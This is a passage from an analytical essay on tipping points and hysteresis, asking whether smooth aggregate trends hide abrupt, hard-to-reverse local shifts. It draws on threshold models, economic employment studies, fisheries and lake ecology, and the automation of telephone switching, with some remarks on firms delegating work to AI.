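The competitive pressure to delegate to AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe amounts to a positive J between firms, but a sudden shift also requires J to be large enough. If firms' thresholds were normally distributed, delegation by all other firms would have to lower a firm's own threshold by more than 2.5 times the standard deviation of the thresholds. It is unknown whether competition over AI is anywhere near that strong.

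Greater heterogeneity raises the coupling needed for a jump, but if the coupling is strong enough, greater heterogeneity can make the jump happen earlier. Suppose each person in a very large crowd joins a riot once a certain share of the crowd is rioting, and these thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25 percent. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the riot stops at about 4 percent of the crowd. With 13 points, nearly everyone ends up rioting, because the wider spread includes more people who are willing to start.

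A jump in the curve of p against F can also happen slowly over time. Suppose J is 30 and F rises to 36, just past the jump, and stays there. If every unit reconsiders once per round, in response to the share that had switched by the previous round, p takes 26 rounds to climb from 27 to 90 percent. For firms that review their choices once a quarter, that is six and a half years. The trend could easily be mistaken for the smooth sum of independent decisions, although it would continue even if the driver stopped rising.

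The limit of about 25 applies when every unit responds equally to all the others. If each unit responds to only a few neighbours, coupling must be much stronger to produce a jump. Bouchaud gives critical values for grids in which each unit is influenced only by those next to it. Converted to the scale used here, the combined influence of a unit's neighbours must reach about 55 on a three-dimensional grid (six neighbours) and about 125 on a flat grid (four neighbours). If the units form a line, no amount of coupling produces a jump in this model. A market in which firms watch the industry's adoption rate is therefore more prone to sudden shifts than one in which they copy a few partners.

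### Testing for influence in real data

The equation for p is a version of the random-field Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets with impurities. Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, apply it to choices such as whether to buy a product or have a child. They code each choice as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1, so the average opinion changes by 2 when everyone switches. Their J is therefore half as large as the J used here, and the critical value in the example becomes about 12.5. (Bouchaud's later review gives 2.5 standard deviations, which is correct for choices coded as 0 or 1. For its own coding of −1 or +1, the correct value is about 1.25.)

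Researchers can rarely measure J or the spread of thresholds directly, so Michard and Bouchaud looked for signs of coupling in the aggregate data. They plotted the speed of change over time and compared the height h and width w of its peak across several populations.

If people ignore each other and populations differ only in how widely thresholds vary, doubling that variation makes the peak twice as wide and half as high, so its height is proportional to w⁻¹. Near the critical coupling, the height is instead proportional to w^(−2/3). To derive this, let ε be the amount by which J falls short of the critical value, and let q be p − 1/2. Close to the midpoint, the driver's distance from its midpoint value is approximately εq + kq³, where k is a constant, so the steepest slope is 1/ε. The steep part ends when the cubic term becomes as large as the linear one, at q of about √ε. By then F has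 moved by an amount proportional to ε^(3/2), so w is proportional to ε^(3/2) while the height is proportional to ε⁻¹.

The exponent of 2/3 is useful because it does not depend on the exact distribution of thresholds. Michard and Bouchaud rescaled each series to the same total change, fitted a bell curve to the peak and compared heights and widths:

| Change | Data | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
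| Fall in birth rates | 12 European countries, 1950–2000 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Spread of mobile phones | 5 European countries, 1994–2003 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| End of applause | 17 recordings from a Paris concert studio | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

All three exponents are close to 2/3 and well below 1. (The paper's abstract swaps the first two.) West Germany's birth rate fell steeply over a short period, while Portugal's fell much more slowly. The authors argue that such differences make a single outside cause, such as the arrival of the contraceptive pill, unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They think the pill started the fall and imitation amplified it.

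The applause data come closest to a controlled experiment. Two audiences of about 1,000 people each heard 11 performances in the same studio. Some applause faded over more than ten seconds, but in a few cases it stopped within about a second, too fast for the recordings to show any gradual decline. The model predicts both kinds of ending, with abrupt ones when people pay close attention to the noise around them. The data on birth rates and phones showed no such jumps. Companies could sell only a limited number of phones at a time, so even a true jump would have looked like a steep slope.

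The evidence for the exponent is suggestive but not strong. The phone result is based on five countries. Michard and Bouchaud discarded five of the 22 applause recordings as too noisy or atypical, including one that died down in two stages, perhaps because half the audience stopped well before the other half. They also had crime figures for US states, but the states were too similar for the test. They concede that the fit in any one case is not particularly impressive and rely on the agreement between three very different cases.

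An exponent below 1 means that narrow peaks contain a smaller share of the total change than wide ones do. Coupling produces this pattern, but an outside event might also produce it by suddenly affecting part of each population while the rest changes slowly. Random errors in the measured widths can lower the exponent too. The test assumes that the driver moved at a similar speed in every country and that coupling was close to its critical strength. The researchers could check neither assumption.

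Bouchaud reports that other researchers later found an exponent of 0.55 ± 0.16 for soap sales at a Swiss online supermarket. Since soap is not an obvious case of social pressure, either people imitate each other in more areas than one would think, or the exponent also turns up without imitation. Bouchaud concludes that a proper test of the model will need more data, preferably with finer time resolution. Researchers could then check whether people switch in bursts with the range of sizes the model predicts for avalanches, which he considers a much clearer sign of imitation than the shape of the overall curve.

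## Does a smooth aggregate mean that the change can be reversed?

A smooth aggregate does not mean that the change can be reversed. Suppose a region's lakes have turned murky one after another over fifty years as the nutrient load rose. Returning the load to its level of 25 years ago will not necessarily clear the lakes that have turned since then, because each lake clears only at a load below the one that made it murky. Averaging across the lakes does not remove the difference between these two loads.

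In *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, van Nes and Scheffer reversed the pressure on rows of isolated patches and found that each row as a whole always showed hysteresis.

The formula for independent units extends to this case. Suppose each unit shifts back when the driver F falls h below the unit's threshold. While F rises, the share of units that have shifted is G(F), as before. If all of them have shifted and F then falls, the share still in the new state is G(F + h), which is the same curve moved h to the left. With thresholds that have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and with h at 15, half the units have shifted when F rises to 50. When F falls back to 50, 93 percent are still in the new state, and F must fall to 35 before the share is back to half. A wider spread of thresholds makes both curves less steep, but the values of F at which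 they reach any given share still differ by 15.

The rising curve does not depend on the gap h, so even a perfect record of the years of rising pressure gives no information about h.

### Why a firm stays in a market it would no longer enter

In economics, the usual source of such a gap is a sunk cost, which is money that a firm cannot recover once spent. In *Economic Hysteresis with Multiple Inputs*, Göcke (2018) considers a firm that can sell one unit per period. It needs capital K, which it can resell if it leaves. It must also spend H to enter, for instance on advertising and a distribution network, and X to leave, for instance on severance pay. If the firm expects today's price and interest rate r to last, it enters when the price is above r(K + H) and leaves when the price is below r(K − X).

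With K at 1,000, H at 200, X at 100 and an interest rate of 5 percent, the firm enters the market when the price rises above 60 and leaves when it falls below 45. At a price of 50, the firm may be in or out, depending on earlier prices.

Uncertainty widens the gap, because a firm that waits can avoid a decision it would regret. If the firm expects the price to rise or fall by 5 next period, with equal odds, and then stay constant, Göcke's formulas give an entry price of about 64.5 and an exit price of about 40.5. Low interest rates reduce the effect of sunk costs, but not the effect of uncertainty. *Labour market reforms and employment hysteresis* (Mota and Vasconcelos, 2022) finds, in a similar model, that the whole gap comes from uncertainty when the interest rate is zero.

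*Real Options Effects on Employment* (Belke and Göcke, 2001) applies the same reasoning to jobs, treating the costs of hiring and firing as sunk costs. If a firm handed purchasing to an AI system, the cost of rehiring purchasing staff would also be a sunk cost.

### Adding up switches with two thresholds

Economists borrowed their method for adding up such firms from the physics of magnets, where it bears the name of Preisach. Mayergoyz and Korman (2021), in *Economic Hysteresis and Its Mathematical Modeling*, describe it as a sum of simple switches. A switch turns on when the driver rises to α, turns off when the driver falls to β, and in between stays as it is. If R is 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, the aggregate at time t is

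A(t) = ∬ μ(α, β) R(α, β, t) dα dβ

The integral covers all threshold pairs with α ≥ β. The function μ is the density of units with each pair, weighted by unit size.

Suppose there are 100 firms, numbered 1 to 100. Firm i enters when the driver reaches i and leaves when the driver drops below i − 30. If the driver rises from 0 to 60, 60 firms are active. If it then falls back to 30, none of them leaves. At 20, firms 51 to 60 have left and 50 remain, compared with 20 at the same level on the way up. At 0, 30 are still active. If the driver is a price, which cannot fall below zero, those 30 never leave.

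| Driver | Active firms, rising from 0 | Active firms, falling from 60 | Active firms, falling from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The firms come and go one at a time, so no column contains a jump. But the number of active firms depends on the driver's past levels as well as its current one. With the driver at 30, there are 30 firms if it has just risen from 0, and 60 if it has come down from 60. If it went up to 60, down to 10 and back up to 30, there are 40. A temporary boost from 30 to 60 and back therefore doubles the number of firms for as long as the driver stays at 30.

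Of the driver's past peaks and troughs, only those that later ones have not exceeded still affect how many firms are active. For example, when the driver passes 80 for the first time, 80 firms are active, whatever smaller ups and downs came before. How fast the driver moved between peaks and troughs makes no difference.

The flat stretch after the peak exists because all the firms have the same gap of 30. If the gaps instead ranged evenly from 0 to 60, regardless of a firm's entry point, about x²/120 firms would have left by the time the driver had fallen by x from its peak of 60. Fewer than one firm would have left when the driver reached 50, about seven or eight at 30, and 30 at 0. The decline would start as soon as the driver turned, but so slowly at first that it would be easy to overlook. But if the firms are nearly identical, the smooth loop becomes the abrupt loop of a single firm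 again, as Belke and Göcke point out.

### Tests on employment and trade

Few studies have established hysteresis of this kind in economic data, and Hughes Hallett and Piscitelli, in *Testing for Hysteresis against Nonlinear Alternatives*, attribute this to the lack of an effective test. Economists often look for a unit root, a property of time series in which every shock has a permanent effect. In the Preisach model, by contrast, a shock's effect lasts only until a later shock exceeds it. Piscitelli, Cross and colleagues (2000), in *A Test for Strong Hysteresis*, call this selective memory and argue that the usual models cannot capture it.

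The most detailed work, Mota's *Weak and Strong Hysteresis in the Dynamics of Labor Demand* (2011), used eleven years of monthly panel data on Portuguese manufacturing firms. Individual firms went through long periods without adjusting their workforce, and tests based on the Preisach model still found signs of hysteresis when employment was added up across firms. The signs were clear among small firms and weaker among large ones. One likely reason is that a fixed cost of hiring or firing, such as legal work, is smaller per job in a large firm.

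The best source for the size of the effect is Mota and Vasconcelos (2019), *Hysteresis and Sources of Aggregate Employment Inertia*. They used monthly data on Portuguese industry from 2000 to 2018, with industrial production standing in for demand. In their model, a simplified version of Preisach's, employment reacts weakly after production changes direction and strongly once the change exceeds a certain band. Employment changed by 0.217 for each unit of change in production inside the band and by 2.006 beyond it, about nine times as much.

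The exact figures may be unreliable. The estimated band is at least 0.21 wide, while the production index stayed between roughly 0.9 and 1.3 throughout, so production could have crossed the band only a few times in 19 years. Mota and Vasconcelos also chose the width that made the model fit best, and ordinary significance tests do not account for such a search. The equation also has no time trend. Portuguese industry had been shedding jobs for decades, and a variable that moves mostly downward can pick up such a decline.

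Their study of labour market reforms includes a trend and uses nearly the same data, up to October 2016, with the variables in logarithms. The extra response beyond the band is 0.747, still clearly above zero, and the response inside the band is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trend may account for part of the difference from the earlier estimate, but the two equations differ in other ways too.

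In the same study, Mota and Vasconcelos let the width of the band change as Portugal loosened its employment protection. Their estimates are 0.12 up to 2007, 0.04 in 2008 and 2009, 0.20 in 2010 and 2011, and 0.07 afterwards. (The paper's text also gives 0.20 for the last period, but its table and conclusions agree with 0.07.) They conclude that cheaper hiring and firing narrowed the band, except when high uncertainty widened it. This explanation only partly fits the estimates, because financial stress, their measure of uncertainty, had already risen sharply in 2007 and 2008, yet the band was narrowest in 2008 and 2009.

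Studies of other countries and sectors mostly find similar results. Mota, Fernandes and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Employment Hysteresis*, find important hysteresis effects in the peripheral countries of the eurozone. *Hysteresis in the Dynamics of Employment by Activity Sector* (2024) finds them across sectors, especially in industry. Cross, Darby and colleagues (1999), in *Hysteresis and Unemployment*, report what they call preliminary results that indices of past extremes help explain the equilibrium level of British unemployment between 1959 and 1996.

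The evidence from trade is more divided. In the 1980s the United States had a persistent trade deficit, and one explanation was that foreign firms had entered the market while the dollar was strong and then stayed. Parsley and Wei (1993), in *Insignificant and Inconsequential Hysteresis*, tested two implications of this explanation, that trade should depend on accumulated past changes in exchange rates as well as on current rates, and that firms' expectations of volatility should affect entry and exit. They found little support for either. By contrast, Kannebley, Baroni and de Prince (2015), in *Macro-Hysteresis Test for Brazilian Exports of Manufactured Products*, found that exports responded more strongly when the currency had lost a lot of value. Hysteresis would produce this asymmetry, but so could other kinds of threshold.

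### What can narrow the loop

The worked example leaves out several things that limit hysteresis in practice, including firms' effect on the price they all receive. Suppose each active firm lowers the price by 1, so that the price equals the driver minus the number of active firms. Raising the driver to 60 now brings in about 30 firms instead of 60. When the driver returns to 20, about 25 firms remain, compared with 10 at the same level on the way up. The surplus is therefore 15 firms, down from 30 without the price effect. But the driver still has to fall by 30 from its peak before any firm leaves, just as it did without that effect.

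Turnover can shrink the surplus further. Firms also close for reasons unrelated to the driver, such as an owner's retirement, and newcomers replace them only if conditions justify paying the entry cost. With the driver at 20 in the original example, 30 of the 50 active firms would not enter today. If a tenth of them close each year, about 14 of them are left after seven years and about 10 after ten, so what looked like permanent hysteresis is actually a slow recovery. Mayergoyz and Korman defend the assumption that speed does not matter by citing the great inertia of large economies, but turnover could easily undermine that assumption over a decade or two.

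For AI, company turnover might have the opposite effect. A company founded with an AI system in charge of purchasing has never employed buyers. The loop widens if companies like this replace older ones that could still return the work to people.

Coupling between neighbours can also narrow the hysteresis loop, depending on how conditions vary from place to place. In van Nes and Scheffer's model, dispersal hardly reduced hysteresis when conditions varied randomly along a row of patches. When conditions changed smoothly along the row, dispersal reduced hysteresis much more, and what remained was largely confined to the period before any patch had shifted.

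The theory of fronts explains why. For an isolated lake in the one-variable model, the gap between turning murky and clearing is 0.77. In a connected row with a smooth gradient, the most exposed patch still holds out until its own m reaches 0.385, but from then on the front follows the place where m is zero, forward when the driver rises and back along the same path when it falls. The murky area disappears when m at the most exposed patch is back to about zero, so the gap is only about half as wide and affects only the start of the shift. (If the whole row turns murky, the clear state faces a similar delay in getting started again.)

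A change is harder to reverse when each unit is influenced by the total. In the model where each unit responds to F + Jp, no unit has hysteresis of its own, but with J at 50 the aggregate jumps up when F rises to 32.3 and does not drop back until F falls to 17.7. Firms that could each return to human decision-making on their own might therefore not do so because their competitors have not.

### Observations that would reveal irreversibility

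The most direct test is to reverse the driver, but the reversal has to be large and lasting. In the worked example, a fall from 60 to 30 changes nothing, and a brief fall of any size would also change little if firms simply took years to react. Keeping the driver at its lower level distinguishes these cases, because slow firms continue to leave while firms with exit thresholds below that level stay.

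Physicists can measure the whole distribution of threshold pairs in a magnet by raising the field to many different levels and reversing it from each one. Mayergoyz and Korman consider such experiments unrealistic for an economy. An economy provides only a few reversals, and each reveals only some of the thresholds. A fall from 60 to 20 shows when firms 51 to 60 leave. It does not show how much further the fall would have to go before firms 1 to 50 left, or anything about firms 61 to 100, which never entered. The economy also changes between recessions, and its distribution of thresholds probably changes with it. Mota and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Play-Hysteresis in the Joint Dynamics of Employment and Investment*, accept that hysteresis cannot be quantified in real time and rely on historical data instead.

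Histories of individual units can provide evidence sooner, because a single firm may lose a customer or face a local price rise while the national trend continues upward. In *Exchange Rates and Trade*, Campa studied individual Spanish manufacturers and found that sunk costs strongly influenced which ones exported. Entering a foreign market appeared to cost much more than leaving one. Exchange-rate uncertainty did not seem to matter, which agrees with Parsley and Wei's result but not with the theory that uncertainty widens the gap.

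Such records need to include the levels of the driver at which each unit switched and switched back. For a unit that has not switched back, they show only that its lower threshold is below any level it has faced since it switched. The capability of AI systems is unlikely to fall, so a test for delegation would have to come from a large price rise, a legal restriction or a long outage. Researchers could then check whether people could still do the work in offices that had lost access to their AI system or found it too expensive.

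## What do field data from ecosystems show?

Few field studies cover enough places for enough years to show both the local shifts and the regional trend. One that does is *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance* (Eklöf, Sundblad and colleagues, 2020), which combined 13,073 samplings of young fish from 477 shallow bays along 1,200 kilometres of Sweden's Baltic coast from 1979 to 2017. It found that the three-spined stickleback, a small fish, had gradually displaced its predators, perch and pike, from the outer islands toward the mainland.

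### A boundary that moved toward the mainland

For each bay and year, Eklöf and colleagues divided the number of young perch and pike by the number of young fish of all three species. The result is 1 if there are only perch and pike and 0 if there are only stickleback. It was at least 0.9 in 48 percent of cases and at most 0.1 in 42 percent, so only a tenth of cases lay in between. (Each case is one bay in one year, so these are not percentages of bays.)

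The index probably makes the split look sharper than it is. Nine perch to one stickleback gives 0.9, a thousand to one gives 0.999, and a survey that misses the stickleback gives exactly 1. Such misses are likely because the method catches only the fish within about five metres of a small underwater explosion. To limit the problem, the study averaged at least five samplings per bay and year. It also checked whether local differences in the water could explain the split. Salinity and cloudiness explained about 11 percent of the variation the main model left unexplained, and the two groups remained.

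Bays near the open sea mostly had stickleback, and bays near the mainland mostly had perch and pike. The distance from the open sea at which the two outcomes were equally likely grew from about 8 kilometres in 1996 to about 21 in 2014, or roughly 700 metres a year. The outer bays were mixed at first and shifted almost completely to stickleback in the 1990s. Most bays in the middle of the archipelago shifted in the early 2000s, when the innermost bays were only beginning to change.

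The longest record from a single place comes from Forsmark, with 34 yearly surveys between 1981 and 2017. Perch dominated before a breakpoint in 2004, and stickleback dominated after it. But perch had already declined rapidly in the early 1990s, and stickleback began to multiply in the early 2000s, so the abrupt change in dominance followed a decade of less visible change. Nobody surveyed the site in 2003, so it is impossible to tell whether the switch took one year or two. This record shows that a local shift can be abrupt, but it provides little evidence of how abrupt the shifts at other sites were.

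Three quarters of the bays have data from only one year, so the regional trend comes mainly from comparing different bays in different years rather than following the same bays over time. Eklöf and colleagues repeated the analysis 500 times with one randomly chosen year per bay. Dominance still depended on both the year and the distance from the sea, and these two effects are enough to make the boundary move inland. The finding that the effect of distance weakened over time was less robust and appeared in only 29 percent of the runs. The evidence for gradual regional change is that the outer, middle and inner bays shifted at different times. The smoothness of the study's fitted curve is not evidence of this, because that type of curve is smooth whatever the data look like.

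Predation in both directions could explain why a bay has either one kind of fish or the other. Perch and pike eat adult stickleback, and stickleback eat the larvae of perch and pike. In 2014 the team surveyed 32 bays, counting adult fish in May and young fish in August, and compared 14 possible diagrams of cause and effect. In the diagram that fitted best, each increase of one standard deviation in adult perch and pike went with a decrease of 0.53 standard deviations in adult stickleback. Bays with more adult stickleback in spring had fewer young perch and pike in summer. Adult perch and pike seemed to help their own young only by reducing the number of stickleback.

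Each side's dominance thus tends to maintain itself. The survey covers a single year and compares bays without manipulating them, so it cannot prove this on its own, but earlier experiments support both links. The team left out a bay with no young perch or pike because they suspected that the fish had already swum away. Excluding it raised the share of variation that the model explained from 17 to 37 percent.

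Regular monitoring largely missed the shift because it did not count fish as small as stickleback and concentrated on the inner archipelago, which the boundary had not yet reached. Surveying the same fish at the same sites more often would not have solved either problem. Eklöf and colleagues could reconstruct the shift only because other projects had counted young fish of all sizes, including in the outer bays.

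No one yet knows whether stickleback would stay dominant if the original pressures eased. Over the same period, seals and cormorants, which eat perch and pike, became more common, and the water warmed. These pressures may be enough to keep the bays in their new state without the feedback. Testing this would mean reversing the pressures, perhaps across the whole sea basin because stickleback populations mix so widely, and seeing whether stickleback still prevented perch and pike from recovering. The order of the shifts also does not show that one bay affected the next, since independent bays along a gradient could shift in the same order. But stickleback migrate between the open sea and the bays every year, so some influence between bays is likely.

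Coral reefs in the Seychelles offer a simpler comparison because the same events hit all of them. *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long‐Term Studies* (2025) describes how they responded to two marine heatwaves about 20 years apart. After the first, some reefs recovered while seaweed took over others. The reefs that had recovered changed less in the second heatwave and recovered faster. One reef that seaweed had taken over returned to coral after the second heatwave, so a shift that lasts for many years can still reverse.

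### A steady catch from emptying fishing grounds

Fishery statistics can hide local collapses even better than a regional average does, because boats move to new grounds. Suppose a fleet opens a new fishing ground every five years until it has used all four. Each ground yields 80 tonnes a year for the first five years, 20 for the next five and nothing after that.

| Years | Ground A | Ground B | Ground C | Ground D | Total catch per year |
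|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 80 | not fished | not fished | not fished | 80 |
| 6–10 | 20 | 80 | not fished | not fished | 100 |
| 11–15 | 0 | 20 | 80 | not fished | 100 |
| 16–20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 21–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The total catch holds steady from year 6 to year 20, although by year 20 the fleet has emptied three grounds and most of the fourth. It then drops by 80 percent because the fleet has no new grounds to move to. The total therefore doesn't fall until almost all the fish are gone, whereas the average clarity of a hundred lakes that turn murky one after another declines as they turn.

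Fisheries scientists call this serial depletion, and the Californian fishery for abalone, a large sea snail, is a well-documented case. According to Rogers-Bennett and colleagues, landings of red abalone declined first and those of pink abalone later, but catches of rarer species and catches from distant grounds made up for the losses and masked the coming collapse. The fishery grew rapidly after the Second World War and looked sustainable for about 25 years, until total landings began to fall in the 1970s.

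White abalone, one of the rarer species, fared worst. *Over-exploitation of a broadcast spawning marine invertebrate* reports an estimate of fewer than 2,600 surviving animals, or 0.1 percent of the number before fishing began, with fewer than 100 at all but one location. Nobody noticed the serial depletion because nobody analysed the catch by area. The paper suggests this may have been because total landings were reasonably stable during the short period when people fished the species. In 2001 white abalone became the first marine invertebrate on the US federal list of endangered species.

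Abalone release their eggs and sperm into the water, so fertilisation becomes less likely as the animals become sparse. A local population could therefore have a threshold below which it no longer replaces itself, and the paper links the decline to failing fertilisation. But the catch history would look much the same if steady overfishing had emptied each ground without any threshold. The grounds were also linked, because boats moved to the next ground as each one emptied. This movement, more than any fixed difference between the grounds, kept the total catch steady.

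*Crustacean resources are vulnerable to serial depletion* (Orensanz et al., 1998) describes a similar decline in crab and shrimp fisheries around the Gulf of Alaska. *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska* (2013) used catches broken down by area from 14 crustacean fisheries, 12 of which had collapsed. Not every collapse there was hidden, since red king crab was the state's most valuable single-species fishery until 1980 and its catch had dropped to zero by 1983.

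### Why large datasets rarely show thresholds

The cases so far cannot show how common abrupt shifts are, since people study a bay or a fishery in detail partly because something dramatic happened to it. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) more systematically compiled 4,601 results from field experiments and observational studies. These were sorted into 36 datasets, each covering one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or the loss of species. Each result compares an ecosystem under pressure with a similar one without it. Most of the original researchers were not looking for thresholds, which reduces the risk that dramatic findings are over-represented.

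If thresholds are common, ecosystems under weak pressure should differ little from the comparison sites, and beyond some level a new group with much larger responses should appear. Hillebrand and colleagues tested for this in three ways:

| Test | Result in the 36 datasets |
|---|---|
| Do responses change at all as pressure increases? | Yes in 23 |
| Does the spread of responses change along the way? | Yes in 8, but only 3 fit a threshold |
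| Do the responses form two separate groups? | No in all 36 |

The three datasets that fitted a threshold covered the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on the respiration of soil microbes. In the other five datasets where the spread changed, it either narrowed or widened only under the most extreme pressure. Even weak pressures sometimes had large effects. Hillebrand and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can define a safe level of pressure from such data.

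But these tests pool many ecosystems, which hides thresholds that differ between them. Hillebrand and colleagues examined this problem with artificial data in which they knew whether a threshold existed. The test for two groups lost all its power with only moderate noise. The paper is less clear about the test for a changing spread. According to the main text, this test needs nearly perfect data unless all ecosystems share a threshold, but according to the methods section, it is highly reliable when the noise is less than half as large as the signal.

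The test for two groups is weak because it can detect only large shifts. If two states are equally common and the results for each follow a bell curve, the combined distribution has two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Across the combined datasets, the most extreme responses to even the weakest pressures were more than fivefold increases or decreases. With that much scatter around each state, a shift would have to change the measured quantity about fivefold before two peaks appeared, so the test would miss a lake becoming three times as murky.

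Other ecologists raised similar objections, pointing to extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. They added that a study can miss a threshold if it covers the wrong area or too short a time. The experiments in the datasets rarely lasted longer than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved. The critics also argued that people can act cautiously without knowing exactly where a threshold lies.

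In their reply, Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agree that thresholds exist and say their main conclusion was only that thresholds are hard to detect. They argue, however, that a long list of positive cases does not show how common thresholds are, because studies that find none are hard to publish. They also doubt that thresholds encourage caution in practice. For example, when scientists give a range of safe catches, fishery managers tend to set quotas near the top.

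Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. The pooled data are good evidence that no single level of pressure works as a warning line for many ecosystems at once, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any one of those ecosystems would shift abruptly.

The evidence against two states in shallow lakes is harder to dismiss, because Davidson and colleagues first checked that their tests could detect two states in simulated lakes. But detection was fairly easy in their main simulation, because both states were possible at every nutrient level and murky lakes had roughly three to seven times as much algal pigment as clear ones. In the theory, both states are possible only within a middle range of nutrient levels, and the limits of that range may differ from lake to lake. The team repeated the analysis for a middle range, but only 27 lakes in that range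 had five-year means.

Davidson and colleagues also have evidence from individual lakes. Davidson and Sayer report sediment records from three shallow lakes in which decades of gradual change preceded the loss of underwater plants. Averaging across lakes cannot explain why these records look gradual, although a single layer of sediment may combine several years. Davidson and colleagues also note that lake managers have often cleared murky water by changing the mix of fish, and that the water usually became murky again within five to ten years unless nutrients fell too. If a clear state were stable under the same conditions, it should have lasted. But this counts against the theory only for lakes in the middle range, because under the theory no clear state exists above that range. In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Daniel Graeber, one of the team, limits the conclusion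 to lakes in temperate zones.

A much larger study has since found many abrupt changes in lakes but few that look like regime shifts. *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* (Soranno, Hanly and colleagues, 2025) used satellite images to estimate the amount of algae in 24,452 lakes each year from 1985 to 2018. About two thirds of the lakes belonged to groups with abrupt changes, but most of these changes were temporary. According to the paper's summary, 13 percent of lakes had the potential for a regime shift. The main text gives 4.5 percent, as a share of the lakes in which climate affected the algae.

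The abrupt changes were most common in 1992, 1998 and 2012. The first two were years of strong El Niño activity, a periodic warming of the Pacific that affects weather worldwide, and 1992 was also unusually cool after a volcanic eruption. In 2012 many regions were hot and dry. Shared weather can therefore cause lakes hundreds of kilometres apart to change in the same year without affecting each other, and averaging across lakes does not smooth such changes away. Abrupt changes were more common in lakes with little human disturbance nearby, so a survey that concentrated on farmland and cities would have found fewer of them.

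*Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization* (2026) reports, based on earlier observations, that about half of the world's drylands have abrupt shifts. It contrasts this with the theory that dryland plants, which often grow in patterns, adjust to drought in small local steps. In the paper's simulations, about 54 percent of transitions involved an abrupt loss of at least half of all plant matter, because variable rainfall and rapid evolution turned small adjustments into large ones. The two percentages are not comparable, since the first is a share of regions and the second a share of simulated transitions. But the observations suggest that differences between patches often fail to make the overall change gradual.

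### Could the whole planet tip?

The same reasoning applies globally. Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, accept that land ecosystems can shift abruptly at local and regional scales, but doubt that these shifts would add up to an abrupt global one. They define a planetary tipping point as a level of pressure at which a global total or average, such as the carbon that all land plants take up, begins to change much faster.

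They name three conditions that make this more likely: ecosystems on different continents respond alike to the same pressure, the pressure is similar everywhere, or strong connections carry a change from one continent to another. The first two matter in combination, because similar ecosystems under very different pressures will still shift at different times. Strong connections might be enough on their own. In the earlier models, these conditions correspond to a narrow spread of thresholds, a common driver and strong coupling.

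Brook and colleagues then go through four pressures and conclude that none of them meets the conditions:

- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, but temperature and rainfall change differently from region to region. An ecosystem that dies back releases carbon and so affects all the others, but this effect is far smaller and slower than that of burning fossil fuels.
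- **Land use.** Turning a forest into pasture has little in common with putting livestock on natural grassland. Total plant growth on land remained fairly stable over the preceding half-century, although land use kept expanding.
- **Habitat fragmentation.** Where thresholds exist, they tend to lie at 10 to 30 percent of the original habitat, but they depend on the species and on what surrounds the remaining patches.
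- **Loss of species.** Species support the working of an ecosystem mainly where they live. The number of species worldwide is falling, but one estimate suggests that new arrivals outnumber local losses on about two thirds of the land.

Some connections between continents exist. Farming in the western United States fed growing numbers of snow geese, which caused abrupt damage to ecosystems in the Arctic, where they spend part of the year. Brook and colleagues regard such links as too few and too weak to synchronise the whole planet. They mention a possible case of real global tipping in the oceans about 200 million years ago, when coral reefs seem to have vanished everywhere at once after a massive release of carbon dioxide made the water warmer and more acidic.

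The weak point of this opinion article is that it never compares the spread of thresholds with the speed at which the pressure rises. It cites estimates that the Amazon rainforest could turn into savanna at a warming of more than 3 to 4 degrees, and that northern forests could change sharply at 3 to 5 degrees. These ranges overlap, so if the planet warmed from 3 to 5 degrees within a few decades, two of the largest forest regions could shift at nearly the same time without any connection between them.

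Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, agree with Brook and colleagues more than one might expect. They argue that past global tipping points were rare and arose from the coupled dynamics of the whole Earth system, not from local ecosystems that interact only weakly. But they point out that evolutionary innovations have transformed the whole planet, which neither differences in local thresholds nor links between ecosystems would explain, so they want the theory of tipping points to include evolution.

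Ice cores and ocean sediments provide good evidence of large, rapid climate shifts, as *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) describes. One leading explanation involves changes in the currents that carry heat through the Atlantic. Such a change could push ecosystems on several continents past their thresholds at once. Brook and colleagues accept that the climate connects ecosystems worldwide over geological time, but their claim is about the coming decades and centuries, so records of the distant past can neither confirm nor refute it.

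Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tipping. If most of the world's ecosystems shifted one after another over two centuries, the global average could change steadily. Brook and colleagues would not count such a steady change as a planetary tipping point, even though little of the original biosphere would be left. They estimate that people have already caused at least one regime shift in perhaps four fifths of the world's ecosystems over several thousand years, and they worry that looking for a single future tipping point draws attention away from these changes.

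## What do economic data show?

For some technologies, economic records give the exact date on which each unit switched, which ecologists rarely know. One example is the replacement of American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Around 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the country's dominant telephone company, moved over half its network to mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these changes city by city from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages.

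### One city at a time

The switch, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Workers cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually changed all at once, while larger ones changed one exchange (a local switching centre) at a time. Of the nearly 3,000 cities in the study, 332 had their first cutover by 1940.

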